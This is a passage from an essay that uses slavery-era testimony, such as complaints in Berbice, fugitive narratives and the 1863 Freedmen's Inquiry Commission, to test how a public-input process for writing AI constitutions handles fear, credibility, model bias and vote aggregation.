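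Burnard concludes that managers on the quiet plantations could settle disputes themselves. Some probably could, but a plantation would also have been quiet if the manager terrified everyone on it. In 1824 Earl Bathurst, the British minister for the colonies, warned that if people could complain only when the Protector visited, a harsh master might frighten them into silence. Managers had to report how often they punished people, so historians could check whether those on the quiet plantations punished people less often.

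Reaching the office was difficult too. Altink (2018), in *Surviving Slavery in the British Caribbean, by Randy M. Browne*, a review of Browne's book, points out that skilled workers and house servants could get away from a plantation more easily than field workers. Complainants were also supposed to carry a pass from the owner or manager, often the person they were complaining about. In 1832 the Protector dismissed a complaint from a nursing mother named Allee mainly because she had no pass. The following year a man named Hope walked more than seventy miles to complain that his manager had locked him up overnight for not finishing his work while ill. The Protector ruled that anyone who could walk that far was fit to work.

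Most complaints failed. Protectors dismissed 107 of the 142 complaints in one sample of health complaints from Berbice and nearby colonies. Only 21 led to a fine, an indictment or a referral to a higher authority, and the other 14 have no recorded outcome. The Fiscal dined with planters and mostly took their side. *‘They were laid down and flogged, their coats are stained with blood’* (Akinkunmi, 2022) describes four nursing mothers who complained in 1819 that, with babies on their backs, they could not weed as much as the others. The Fiscal went to look and decided they had greatly exaggerated.

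Some complainants were themselves punished. The Fiscal had a man named Scipio flogged in front of his whole work gang for making what he judged to be a false accusation. He also ordered the punishment of another man, Billy, who had complained that his owner stood on his shoulders during a flogging. Burnard says that cases occasionally ended like this, which is too vague to turn into a percentage, and the Fiscal's orders would not include what managers did later in private. The Fiscal strongly disapproved of owners who punished people for complaining, but even occasional punishments by his own order could deter others, especially those who had watched Scipio's flogging.

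Enslaved people still brought complaints because they sometimes won. When Klaas's owner sold him to an estate 25 miles from his elderly mother, the Fiscal let him choose his own buyer. In neighbouring Demerara, five women complained in 1829 about punishments that had gone on for days. The Protector fined their manager a thousand guilders, though for breaking a rule about double punishments and not for overworking them.

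What the complainants did not ask for matters just as much for the 1850 case. Quamy, speaking for 22 others, began by acknowledging "That we know we are purchased to work." Another, Louis, began by saying he was neither lazy nor a runaway. They asked for lighter work, food, and coffins for the dead. Burnard takes the complaints as evidence that enslaved people generally put up with most aspects of slavery and protested only what they found especially unjust.

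I think the lack of demands for abolition in complaints to the Fiscal is weak evidence that enslaved people accepted slavery. The Fiscal could order a manager to stop using his horsewhip, but he could not abolish slavery, so asking him to would have been pointless and obviously dangerous. In 1823 thousands of enslaved people in Demerara rose in revolt, many of them believing that the king had granted their freedom and the planters were withholding it.

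Even someone who appeared to choose slavery might not have preferred it to freedom. Hendrick, a man from Berbice, passed up a chance of freedom in the United States and went back with his owner to be near his family. His owner then sold him far away from them.

A constitution process run on the Berbice model would have collected real testimony, some of it very detailed. The organisers would have learned a lot about rations and sick children, but they might easily have concluded that enslaved people wanted an AI model to help slaveholders run their plantations more fairly.

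### Anonymity and its limits

Modern organisers usually deal with fear by promising anonymity. For Collective Constitutional AI, Huang and colleagues stored only a random identifier for each participant. This is good practice, and it protects people against a later leak or a curious employee at the company.

Anonymity does much less for someone whose owner controls the room where she is questioned. He could stand behind her as she answered, or make her repeat her answers to him afterwards. She would also have to trust a stranger's promise about what would happen to the data, when she had good reason to suspect that the stranger was a spy.

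The content of her statements could also identify her. Participants on Polis see each other's statements, and in 1850 some participants would have been slaveholders. If a woman wrote that her owner had sold two of her children to Alabama the previous March, he could recognize her without a name. She could leave out such details, but they are most of what makes her statement testimony. Douglass included names and places in his autobiography, partly because many people doubted that he had ever been enslaved, and then had to leave for Britain to avoid recapture.

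### Randomised response and list experiments

Some survey methods hide a person's true answer even from the interviewer. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed the first version of randomised response in 1965. In a common later version, each participant secretly rolls a die before answering a sensitive yes-or-no question. Anyone who rolls a one says "yes" and anyone who rolls a six says "no", whatever their true answer. Everyone else tells the truth. The interviewer never sees the die, so they can't know whether any one person's "yes" is true.

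The organisers can still work out the overall result. Suppose they ask the 138 enslaved people in the imagined sample whether slavery should end, and 98% think it should:

1. About 23 people roll a one and say "yes", and about 23 roll a six and say "no".
2. The other 92 answer truthfully, and about 90 of them say "yes".
3. The organisers count 113 people saying "yes". They subtract the 23 whom the die told to say it, which leaves 90.
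4. They divide 90 by 92 and get 98%.

The method is less precise, with a margin of error of about ten points either way, compared with two or three for a direct question that everyone answered honestly.

This works well for hiding an unusual opinion. If only 10% of the group held the dangerous opinion, about two-thirds of the people who said "yes" would not hold it, so anyone who said "yes" could plausibly blame the die. But when 98% hold it, the die gives them almost no protection. Even among the 25 people who said "no", about nine in ten would want slavery to end, because most of them said "no" only because of the die roll. A slaveholder who saw the result for his own plantation would know that nearly everyone on it wanted slavery to end.

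He might also whip everyone who said "yes", regardless of the die. A participant who expected this would say "no" whatever she rolled, and the calculation would give the wrong result.

A list experiment avoids this because participants say only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. The organisers divide them at random into two groups. One hears four harmless statements, such as "Sunday should be a day of rest", and the other hears the same four plus "Slavery should end". If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 3.08, the difference of 0.98 means that 98% agreed that slavery should end.

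A person who agrees with all five reveals her answer to each one, so the organisers would have to include something that almost everyone rejects. The method also needs many more people, because with 69 in each group and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error would be about 33 points either way.

Such methods can reveal much that people hide when they fear the state. In a 2024 study, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found that more than 90% of Chinese participants said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but list experiments put support at only 50% to 70%. Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro tested the methods against a known result by asking people in Mississippi how they had voted on a 2011 anti-abortion amendment and comparing the answers with the official count. Direct questions badly underestimated the "no" vote, list experiments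 did better, and randomised response came closest.

However, each method produces only a percentage. Organisers in 1850 could have used a list experiment to estimate how many people had seen an owner sell a child away from its mother, but only if they already knew to include such sales on the list. The woman in Virginia could not have used a list experiment to propose a rule about slave catchers.

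### Labour audits in Xinjiang

Companies that buy goods from Xinjiang, in western China, have recently had to interview workers in a similarly controlled setting. The Chinese government has moved large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities into factory and farm work through state labour programmes, and researchers and several governments say that many cannot refuse. Companies often respond to such allegations by paying auditors to visit factories and interview workers.

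In 2020 the US government warned businesses not to rely on auditors' interviews with workers in Xinjiang, because of the surveillance in the region and workers' fear of giving accurate answers. It added that auditors might have to use government translators, and that the authorities had reportedly detained or threatened some auditors. Several large audit firms stopped offering labour audits there that year.

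Volkswagen commissioned an audit anyway for a plant it jointly owned in the regional capital, Urumqi. In December 2023 it announced that the auditors had found no sign of forced labour among the 197 employees. Markus Löning, the former German human rights commissioner whose firm ran the audit, acknowledged that workers who knew of something could not say so in an interview, and said he had relied mainly on documents. The researcher Adrian Zenz later obtained the confidential report and wrote that the auditors had streamed the interviews live to a law firm's office in Shenzhen.

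When workers fear reprisal, their reassurances are weak evidence. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that a particular worker is there against his will. A willing worker would say that all was well 99% of the time, and a coerced worker would say it 97% of the time. After hearing that all is well, the auditor should lower the estimate only from 30% to 29.6%. A report based on a hundred such interviews would look impressive but contain very little information about any of the workers.

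A complaint is much stronger evidence than silence. With the same invented numbers, a coerced worker is three times as likely to complain as a willing one, so one complaint should raise the estimate from 30% to 56%. For the same reason, the 768 complainants in Berbice deserve more weight than the silence of the plantations that sent nobody.

### Talking to an AI interviewer

An AI model could now conduct the interviews, and people tell machines some things they keep from other people. In 1998, Charles Turner and colleagues reported on a survey in which some American teenage boys filled in a paper form and others heard the questions through headphones and answered on a computer. On paper, 1.5% reported sexual contact with another male, compared with 5.5% on the computer. Headphones would also have suited enslaved participants, because they could have listened to the questions instead of reading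 them, and nobody else in the room would have heard.

The effect seems to depend on who people think is listening. Gale Lucas and colleagues (2014) had 239 people talk to the same kind of animated interviewer on a screen. Some believed a computer was running it, and others believed a person was controlling it remotely. Those who believed it was a computer were less afraid of disclosing personal information and showed more sadness.

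More recent systems hold real conversations. In late 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question 1,250 professionals about their work, and many described hiding their use of AI from colleagues who disapproved of it. In a 2025 study, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 job applicants, mostly in the Philippines, to a human recruiter or an AI voice interviewer. Applicants who spoke to the AI were about half as likely to report gender discrimination in the interview. This measures how applicants felt they were treated, not how much they disclosed, but they did have a possible job at stake.

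These results are encouraging for people who fear embarrassment or a prejudiced interviewer. Susan Hamlin feared how a human listener would react, so she might well have told a machine what she told Ladson, provided she did not think it belonged to the welfare office.

An enslaved person talking to an AI in 1850 would have worried about who might obtain a record of the conversation. AI companies usually keep conversations for a time, and other people can sometimes obtain them. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, as evidence in a copyright case. The order stayed in force for several months. A Virginia court in 1850 could have issued a similar order for a slaveholder who argued that the speaker was his property.

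Organisers following today's norms could have reduced the danger by making no recordings, meeting people away from the plantation and hiring Black interviewers whom the community already trusted. They would have learned most from people whom slaveholders could no longer reach, such as the refugees Drew met in Canada. Even there, a refugee with a wife or children still in Maryland had to consider what the family's owner might do if he read Drew's book.

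## Whether the testimony would have been believed

The refugees who talked to Drew took a risk that could be worthwhile only if his readers believed them. A participatory process also depends on whether people believe the testimony. Even if the organisers reach an enslaved woman, ask for her views and protect her, the other participants can still decide that she is lying or doesn't understand her own situation.

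### Prejudice and silence

Fricker (2007) gives the standard account of testimonial injustice, in which prejudice about who a speaker is leads a hearer to give them less credibility than they deserve. Her main example is the trial of Tom Robinson, a Black man in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The evidence shows that he could not have beaten the woman he is accused of raping, but the white jurors convict him, and Fricker stresses that they sincerely think he is guilty. The prosecutor even treats his running away as evidence against him.

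When Hope walked seventy miles to complain, the Protector of Slaves in Berbice reasoned in much the same way, taking the walk as proof that Hope had been fit to work. It is harder to say whether this was testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense, because she excludes honest mistakes and we can't tell the Protector's motive from one ruling.

Fricker thinks prejudice seldom makes a hearer reject a plainly believable statement. It usually lowers the speaker's credibility a little, which matters when that is enough to stop the hearer from believing her. Suppose a reader in 1850 thinks there is a 20% chance that owners commonly sell children away from their mothers. If he thinks a witness is five times as likely to report this when it is true as when it is false, one account should raise his estimate to 56%. If prejudice makes him think she is only 1.2 times as likely, the same account should raise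 his estimate to 23%.

Ten independent accounts would bring even the prejudiced reader to 61%. But if he suspects that abolitionists coached all ten witnesses, the ten count as one and he stays at 23%. People who published such accounts therefore had to show that their witnesses were independent as well as honest.

Slaveholders, by contrast, were given too much credibility. Fricker argues that this kind of excess does not normally wrong anybody, because credibility is not a scarce good. Yet she describes Robinson's trial as a zero-sum contest between his word and a white woman's. The philosopher José Medina argues that credibility is comparative in this way, and he seems right about the 1850 case. A participant who believed a slaveholder's report that everyone on his plantation was content would have to doubt anyone there who said otherwise.

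Prejudice can also prevent people from being asked to testify. *Anticipatory Epistemic Injustice* (Lee, 2021) describes this exclusion of people with low credibility, which Fricker calls pre-emptive testimonial injustice. The Senate did something very similar when it dropped a question about enslaved women's children from the 1850 census, after William King argued that many mothers could not answer it.

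The philosopher Kristie Dotson distinguishes two further ways of silencing a speaker, which Warman (2021), in *Testimonial Smothering and Domestic Violence Disclosure in Clinical Contexts*, sets side by side. In quieting, the audience fails to recognise the speaker as someone who knows anything. In smothering, the speaker cuts down her own testimony to what the audience can handle. Dotson gives three conditions for smothering:

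1. The audience could easily misunderstand the testimony, and the misunderstanding would do harm.
2. The audience has shown the speaker that it cannot handle such testimony.
3. This failing comes, or appears to come, from a harmful ignorance rooted in the audience's social position.

Harriet Jacobs, who escaped from slavery in North Carolina, kept most of her story private for years. Her owner's father had harassed her sexually from her teens, and she had two children with another white man, partly in the hope of protection. White readers could easily have taken this as confirmation that Black women were immoral, because they judged women by a standard of chastity that assumed a woman could refuse. When Jacobs published her story, she wrote that it would have been "more pleasant to me to have been silent".

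Jacobs's case clearly meets the first and third conditions. The second is less clear, since most of her readers had not had the chance to show her whether they would misunderstand her. Warman reports an objection that a speaker can reasonably expect to be misunderstood without waiting for proof, and Jacobs is a good example of why the second condition needs loosening.

Even a good listener may not hear everything. Jacobs's friend Amy Post, a committed abolitionist, recalled how painful Jacobs found it to tell her the story in private. Lee argues that shame or fear can lead people to hold back even from a willing audience. Organisers with today's norms could therefore choose excellent interviewers, promise anonymity and still hear a shortened account. They might do better by coming back several times than by adding questions to one interview.

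### Laws against Black testimony

Several states wrote quieting into law. From 1807 to 1849, Ohio, a free state, barred Black people from testifying in any case with a white party. *Ohio's "Black Laws"* (Biddle, 2025) describes a trial in which a judge excluded the testimony of eight Black men who had seen a white man commit murder, and the killer went free. In another case, white men robbed a Black family, and one of the robbers confessed. The court still acquitted the men because the family was not allowed to swear that the stolen goods were theirs.

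In 1840 white men shot Charles Scott, a free Black man, at his fireside near Cincinnati after he refused to drop a lawsuit against them. His wife was singing with him at the time, but she could not testify. The court convicted the killers only because a light-skinned friend had also been in the room, and she could testify because the judge decided she was more white than Black.

Illinois had a similar bar, and California adopted one for criminal cases against white defendants in 1850. Most slave states went further, but Louisiana let free Black witnesses testify against white people. From 1799, Delaware admitted them in criminal cases if no competent white witness had been present, though never to name a white man as the father of an illegitimate child. In 1840, three white men accused of kidnapping a free Black boy in Delaware argued that the boy could not testify because a white accomplice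 was available to testify instead. The judge rejected this argument, saying it would encourage criminals to bring more accomplices.

These exceptions suggest that many legislators did not really think Black witnesses were incapable of telling the truth. Slave states regularly accepted enslaved people's testimony against other Black people. In 1800 Virginia hanged Gabriel, an enslaved blacksmith, and about 25 others for planning a revolt, largely on the word of enslaved witnesses. So the bars protected white people from evidence that courts trusted when a Black man's life was at stake. Fricker's example of a sincere but prejudiced juror explains only part of this, because some hearers in 1850 would have understood an enslaved witness and still refused to count her testimony.

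The Fugitive Slave Act extended the refusal to hear enslaved people's testimony to free states. A claimant could have someone arrested on a sworn statement, there was no jury, and the alleged fugitive's testimony could be admitted "in no trial or hearing" under the act. The commissioner who decided the case received ten dollars for sending the person south and five for releasing them. James Hamlet, a porter in New York, was the first person sent back, within days of the act's passage. He said he was free because his mother had been free. If true, this would have settled the case, but the commissioner could not consider his testimony. New Yorkers later raised $800 to buy his freedom.

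Although these rules would not have applied to a survey, free people learned from them whose word counted, and an organiser checking a disputed statement might well have borrowed the courts' standard. In 1832 Ohio's legislature narrowly rejected a compromise that would have admitted a Black man's testimony if a white man vouched for him, which was much the same rule that publishers were already using.

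### White sponsors and doubtful readers

Frederick Douglass's 1845 autobiography has "Written by Himself" on the title page. A preface by William Lloyd Garrison and a letter by Wendell Phillips, both white abolitionists, come before Douglass's own text. In the preface, Garrison assured readers that Douglass had exaggerated nothing.

A. C. C. Thompson, a white man who had lived near one of Frederick Douglass's owners, published an attack on Douglass's autobiography. He said he had known Douglass as Frederick Bailey, an ordinary and uneducated man who could not have written it. Douglass thanked Thompson for confirming to doubters that he had been enslaved.

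Sponsors could also limit what a witness said. In 1855 Douglass recalled that a white colleague on the lecture circuit had told him, "Give us the facts, we will take care of the philosophy." Others advised him to keep some of the plantation in his speech so that audiences would believe him. He wanted to denounce slavery as well as describe it. For the introduction to his 1855 autobiography he turned to James McCune Smith, a Black physician. A participatory process that collects experiences from participants and leaves the principles to its staff divides the work as Douglass's colleague proposed.

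The abolitionists were cautious partly because an earlier narrative had embarrassed them. In 1838 the American Anti-Slavery Society published the story that a fugitive calling himself James Williams had told to the poet John Greenleaf Whittier. An Alabama newspaper editor could not match its people and places to real ones, and the society withdrew the book within months. In 2013 the researcher Hank Trent identified the man as Shadrach Wilkins and found that he had disguised names and mixed invention with real experience. As a fugitive, Wilkins had good reasons to change names, but the changes made him look like a fraud.

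Jacobs had an even harder time. In 1853 Post wrote to Harriet Beecher Stowe, the author of *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, asking for help with the story. Stowe checked whether it was true by sending the letter to Jacobs's employer, whom Jacobs had not told about the sexual history it described. Jacobs decided to write the book herself. It appeared in 1861 as *Incidents in the Life of a Slave Girl*, under the name Linda Brent, with a white writer, Lydia Maria Child, as editor. Child vouched for the book in an introduction and persuaded Jacobs to drop a closing chapter about John Brown, who had tried to start a slave revolt in 1859.

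For much of the twentieth century, scholars thought Harriet Jacobs's *Incidents in the Life of a Slave Girl* was a novel by its editor, Lydia Maria Child. In 1972 John Blassingame, a leading historian of slavery who relied heavily on enslaved people's accounts, judged it unconvincing, partly because it was too orderly and melodramatic. Jean Fagan Yellin then matched the book to Jacobs's letters and to local records, and published the evidence in the 1980s. Blassingame wanted to recover enslaved people's testimony, so well-meaning organisers could make the same mistake. A real account can fail a plausibility check because the events were extraordinary, as when Jacobs described hiding for nearly seven years in a crawl space under a roof.

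### Why Weld quoted slaveholders

Theodore Weld, a white abolitionist, tried to avoid the problem of whether readers would believe the testimony. He compiled *American Slavery As It Is* (1839) with his wife, Angelina Grimké Weld, and her sister, Sarah Grimké, who came from a South Carolina slaveholding family. They searched thousands of southern newspapers for what slaveholders said about themselves, and found the best material in advertisements for runaways. Micajah Ricks of North Carolina, describing a woman who had fled with two children, wrote that he had burned her face with a hot iron and "tried to make the letter M".

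Weld addressed the reader as a juror. A reader who distrusted abolitionists and Black witnesses could still believe Ricks, because he had no reason to invent the burn and needed an accurate description to get the woman back. The book sold about 100,000 copies in its first year, and Stowe later drew on it.

Ricks recorded the letter on the woman's face but not what she thought of him or where she hoped to take her children. A process that relied on such evidence alone could establish that slavery was cruel without revealing anything enslaved people wanted. Such evidence works best as a check on testimony, and organisers today could use company records or court filings to support workers' accounts in the same way.

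### Anderson on power and contention

Weld assumed that readers who accepted the facts would condemn slavery. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson doubts that facts and arguments are usually enough. In Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she sets out the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Moral rules are rules for living together that everyone could accept, so what people can actually accept is partly a question of fact.
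2. Powerful people can impose rules on others who have little choice but to go along.
3. They then tend to mistake this compliance for acceptance, and they have an interest in the mistake.
4. Argument alone seldom corrects it, because they can go on as before whatever anyone says.
5. People living under the rules therefore have to show that they reject them, in ways that disrupt the usual order.

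Anderson calls the last step contention, which includes petitions, boycotts, strikes, flight and revolt. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), she adds that people are more likely to correct systematic moral bias when everyone affected can take part in testing new arrangements. Moody-Adams, in *Making Space for Justice*, similarly treats social movements, including abolitionism, as a form of moral inquiry.

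Anderson's example of biased reasoning is the French philosopher Condorcet, who hated slavery. He thought that women should have equal rights at once because anything less violated their rights. He said that anything less violated enslaved people's rights too, but he proposed to free many of them only after decades, to spare slaveholders and the economy. No enslaved person had a chance to tell him what those decades would be like.

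Flight was evidence against the claim that enslaved people were better off than northern workers. Anderson points out that people kept escaping north, while free workers did not go south and ask to be enslaved. Nobody has to trust an enslaved witness to accept this. The 1850 census counted only 1,011 people who had escaped during the previous year and were still missing, or about one in 3,200 enslaved people. Escape was dangerous, so this low rate is weak evidence of contentment, as was the quiet on the plantations in Berbice, although slaveholders could cite it. The fact that free workers did not seek enslavement is much stronger evidence about which condition people preferred.

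The evidence that contention changed minds is mixed. Tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica revolted at the end of 1831. Parliament abolished slavery in most British colonies in 1833, after more than a million people had signed petitions. Nat Turner's revolt in Virginia in August 1831 led the state's legislators to debate emancipation for about two weeks the following January, but they voted 73 to 58 against acting and soon passed harsher laws for Black Virginians. The Jamaican rebels had allies in a distant parliament that did not depend on slavery, while the audience for Turner's revolt was largely the people it threatened.

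Contemporaries thought that narratives also persuaded some readers without any disruption. In 1849 a Boston newspaper reviewing the autobiography of Henry Bibb, another fugitive, said that reasoning only provoked counter-arguments but that "narratives of slaves go right to the hearts of men". Douglass's 1845 book had sold about 30,000 copies by 1860. These sales are weak evidence that the book changed minds, because sympathetic people were the most likely to buy it.

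Amos Adams Lawrence, a rich Boston textile merchant, had these books around him for years and remained a conservative. In 1854 federal troops marched Anthony Burns, a fugitive from Virginia, through Boston to a ship that would return him to slavery. Lawrence wrote that he and his friends had gone to bed as conservatives and "waked up stark mad Abolitionists". His change supports Anderson's argument, but it is one man's story, and the books may have prepared him for it.

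In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown suggests that failure to believe slavery was wrong was often not the obstacle. He says it took little insight to see that treating a person as a thing was wrong, and people found justifications because they did not know how to act on that knowledge. If so, more testimony would have helped less than a practical proposal. A rule for an AI model is at least a small practical proposal, since a participant could vote to stop the model from helping slave catchers without having to work out how to achieve emancipation.

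Anderson's view that the powerful correct themselves only under pressure cannot be strictly true. It implies that groups that cannot organise, such as young children or animals, can expect very little, yet many countries have laws protecting both. This objection does not refute the narrower claim that people with an interest in a practice are unlikely to give it up after merely hearing a complaint, which is what matters for the 1850 case.

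### The 1863 Commission

The American Freedmen's Inquiry Commission heard testimony after the balance of power had changed. Edwin Stanton, the Secretary of War, set it up in March 1863, two months after the Emancipation Proclamation, to advise on what the government should do for newly freed people. Its three white members, Robert Dale Owen, Samuel Gridley Howe and James McKaye, travelled to areas under Union control and to Canada to question army officers, planters and formerly enslaved people.

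Solomon Bradley, who had worked as a blacksmith in South Carolina, told the federal commissioners about a woman whose owner had whipped her and dropped hot sealing wax on the wounds for burning the breakfast waffles. McKaye printed the account in his own report. Harry McMillan, also from South Carolina, said he would rather grow his own cotton than work for wages. Three years earlier, no southern court would have let these witnesses testify against a white man, but the commissioners believed much of what they said.

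The commissioners were less willing to treat freed people as capable of reasoning about policy. Their final report in 1864 described Africans as "a knowing rather than a thinking race". The report helped lead to the Freedmen's Bureau, the federal agency for freed people. Most of the testimony, however, stayed in government files until Blassingame published a selection in 1977.

All three commissioners had opposed slavery before the war, so the change in power was not the only reason they listened. But that change gave them an official commission, an army to protect the witnesses and a government that needed the answers. An organiser in 1850 could have recruited three equally sympathetic men, but they would have had none of these.

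Being believed can also matter to the person who testifies, whatever follows. *Epistemic Reparations and the Right to Be Known* (Lackey, 2022) begins with Lucas Baba Sikwepere, whom a South African police officer shot and blinded during apartheid. When he testified to the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission in the 1990s, he said that telling his story felt like getting his sight back. That is a good reason to take testimony respectfully, but respectful listening would not have protected anyone from a slave catcher.

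### Whether free participants would have changed their votes

Participants in Collective Constitutional AI voted on one another's statements but did not discuss them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that deliberation could have produced "a more reflective public voice". On Polis, the proposal from the woman in Virginia would have appeared as a single sentence with no author and no reasons. Anonymity would have protected it from readers who dismissed anything an enslaved woman said, but the format would also have removed her account of how her children were sold, which was her best chance of changing anybody's mind.

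The researchers also did not compare how demographic groups voted, because they worried about privacy and about appearing to speak for particular groups. In 1850 the same caution would have hidden an almost unanimous vote by enslaved people. Separating the results by legal status would have revealed that vote without naming anyone.

Experiments suggest that hearing a personal story can change some votes. In 2016 David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported that conversations of about ten minutes on Miami doorsteps, in which canvassers and voters talked about times others had judged them, reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. In 2020 they published three larger experiments with 6,869 voters and 230 canvassers. In one of them, arguments alone had no detectable effect on attitudes towards unauthorised immigrants. When canvassers also exchanged stories without judging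 the voter, attitudes improved by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. Their later work indicates that hearing about the other group's experiences accounts for much of the effect.

An effect of 0.08 is small. In the earlier invented example, 30% of free people favoured abolition. A shift of that size would raise their support to about 33%, and support in the whole population from 39% to 42%. For a majority of the whole population to favour abolition, about 42% of free people would have to support it, a shift roughly four times as large. The Miami study found a considerably bigger effect than the later ones, so a majority is possible, but organisers could not count on it.

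Longer discussion can change opinions more. In 2019 James Fishkin and his colleagues held a four-day Deliberative Poll in Dallas with 523 registered voters. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to come legally fell from 79% to 40%. This was one of the largest shifts, and people who agree to spend four days discussing politics may be unusually open to persuasion. Because the participants were all registered voters, and therefore citizens, they changed their minds without hearing from an undocumented participant.

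None of these voters stood to lose property. Many slaveholders held most of their wealth in enslaved people and had spent their lives justifying slavery. Free people in the North had less at stake, so the experiments' results probably apply better to them. Many white southerners who owned no slaves would fall somewhere in between, since they depended on slaveholders for credit and work, and some hoped to become slaveholders.

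Enslaved participants would also have had to sit in the same room as slaveholders. A discussion between a slaveholder and a woman he could buy would have resembled Susan Hamlin's interview with Jessie Butler more than a conversation on a Miami doorstep. Organisers could instead have played recorded testimony to groups of free people, or invited refugees who had escaped to Canada to speak. The two sides would not have exchanged stories, but free people would still have heard the testimony, which seems to matter most.

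### Language models as readers

In a large participatory process today, a language model may be the first to read a person's account, and language models have biases. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models matched texts in African American English and standard American English. The models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English. In hypothetical trials where the text was the only evidence, they convicted speakers of African American English 69% of the time and speakers of standard American English 62% of the time. When asked directly about Black people, the same models gave mostly positive answers, so a check that relied on direct questions would have missed the bias.

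A 2025 study by Minh Duc Bui and colleagues found a similar bias against speakers of German dialects, and it grew stronger when the prompt named the dialect. An organiser who labels each transcript with the speaker's dialect, hoping the model will allow for it, could therefore increase the bias.

Summaries can be unfair even when the source text contains no dialect. In 2025 Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics took care records for 617 people, made a second version of each that changed only the person's gender, and had models summarise both. Google's Gemma described men's health problems in more serious terms than women's. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. Whether a caseworker sees how ill a woman is can therefore depend on which model wrote the summary.

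Minority opinions also get lost when a model condenses thousands of comments. DeliberationBank, a 2025 dataset, contains opinions from 3,000 people on ten public questions and judgments of the summaries by another 4,500. The 18 language models tested persistently under-represented minority positions. Results can improve when participants get to respond. In a 2024 experiment by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, an AI system drafted a group statement, participants criticised it and the system revised it. The revised statements gave weight to dissenting views, and participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators.

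These studies tested models that are now at least a year old, and current ones may do better. Organisers can easily check by repeating Rickman's test on their own material, changing the speaker's race, dialect or legal status while keeping the facts the same. The test would not detect a model that softened every account equally, for instance by summarising the sale of a woman's children as "concerns about family separation". The woman herself could notice the change if someone read the summary back to her.

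## How votes and statements become rules

Even if the organisers received a fair summary of every account, they would have far more statements than a constitution can hold, and some would contradict each other. Somebody would have to decide which ones become rules. The examples below assume that enslaved people were in the sample and could vote, which already favours the process.

### From 1,127 submissions to 75 principles

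Huang and colleagues wrote 21 seed statements for Collective Constitutional AI to show the first participants what a usable rule looked like. They based seven on Anthropic's constitution and tried to cover a range of views with the rest. In pilots without seed statements, people were often confused and proposed things outside the scope of the exercise.

CIP alone cut the participants' 1,127 submissions to 275, using criteria fixed in advance. It removed duplicates, unclear statements, and proposals about the product rather than the model's values. One proposal about the product would have restricted AI "from those with a criminal record", according to Huang and colleagues. This filter is sensible for a method that can only train behaviour. But an enslaved participant might well have proposed that slave catchers be barred from using the model, and CIP would probably have removed that too.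 To get past the filter, she would have had to know to ask instead that the model refuse to help slave catchers.

Participants cast about 38 votes each, so a typical participant voted on roughly one statement in seven. In a sample with 138 enslaved people, about 19 of them would have voted on any given statement.

Polis sorts participants by how they vote. It places them on a two-dimensional map, where people who vote alike are close together, and then divides the map into opinion groups. In this exercise it found two. Huang and colleagues gave each statement a score called group-aware consensus (GAC), which multiplies the rates of agreement in the groups:

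GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

Here P(agree | group A, s) is the estimated probability that a random member of group A agrees with statement s. Each additional group adds another term to the product. A score of 1 means everyone agrees, and 0 means nobody in at least one group does. Because only agreement raises the score, a frightened participant who passes on a proslavery rule lowers its score as much as one who openly disagrees. The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, adds a few imaginary votes to each group's total so that a handful of real votes cannot produce an extreme estimate.

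The scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. The formula has no cut-off, so the team based one on Anthropic's constitution. They counted 95 distinct ideas in it and accepted the public's highest-scoring statements until they had the same number, because they thought training was more likely to work on a text of similar length and density. The lowest accepted score was about 0.723. If Anthropic's staff had put more ideas into their constitution, more of the public's statements would have become rules.

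This is a high threshold. A statement that 85% of both groups support scores 0.7225 and just fails. With four groups, a statement with 90% support in each would score 0.66 and also fail.

Finally, the team merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is least scary." This left 75 principles.

### What happened to slavery

The 25th principle is to choose the response "that least endorses torture, slavery, or cruelty". The organisers had supplied this rule: it matches one of their seed statements, "The AI should not endorse torture, slavery or cruelty", which they had drawn from Anthropic's constitution. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* prints the two constitutions together and traces the company's version of the rule to Articles 4 and 5 of the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.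 Because the participants approved a rule they had been given, its adoption is not evidence that a public process can discover that slavery is wrong.

The public version is also weaker than Anthropic's constitution, which asks for the response that "most discourages and opposes" slavery. A model that only avoids endorsing slavery could still help a slave catcher by telling him which roads lead north.

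Huang and colleagues think the seeds probably did not materially change the final text, since only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. This is plausible for honesty and accuracy, where the team merged 13 similar statements. It is less convincing for slavery, because their list of merged statements includes nothing else on the subject. Someone might still have proposed the rule if the organisers had not, and a moderator may have deleted a participant's version as a duplicate of the seed.

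Two other seeds are relevant to the 1850 case. One asked the AI to "prioritize the needs of marginalized communities", and the other to "actively address and rectify historical injustices". Neither has a counterpart among the 75 principles. The closest are general rules against racism and for treating everyone equally. The team had tagged these two seeds and six others as potentially controversial. Of those eight, only one, on conspiracy theories, has anything like a counterpart in the final text, compared with at least nine of the other 13.

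Both seeds presumably scored below 0.723, but this does not show that participants disliked them. A statement with 84% support in each group would fail, and so would one supported by everybody in one group and nobody in the other. The final text would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires the votes within each group, which the team released with its code.

Organisers in 1850 who held today's norms could have used seeds to put the proposal about slave catchers on the ballot themselves, so that no enslaved participant had to write it or risk being identified as its author. Organisers with the norms of 1850 had no Universal Declaration to borrow from, but an obvious source for their seeds was the federal Constitution, which required people who escaped from slavery into another state to be "delivered up" to their owners.

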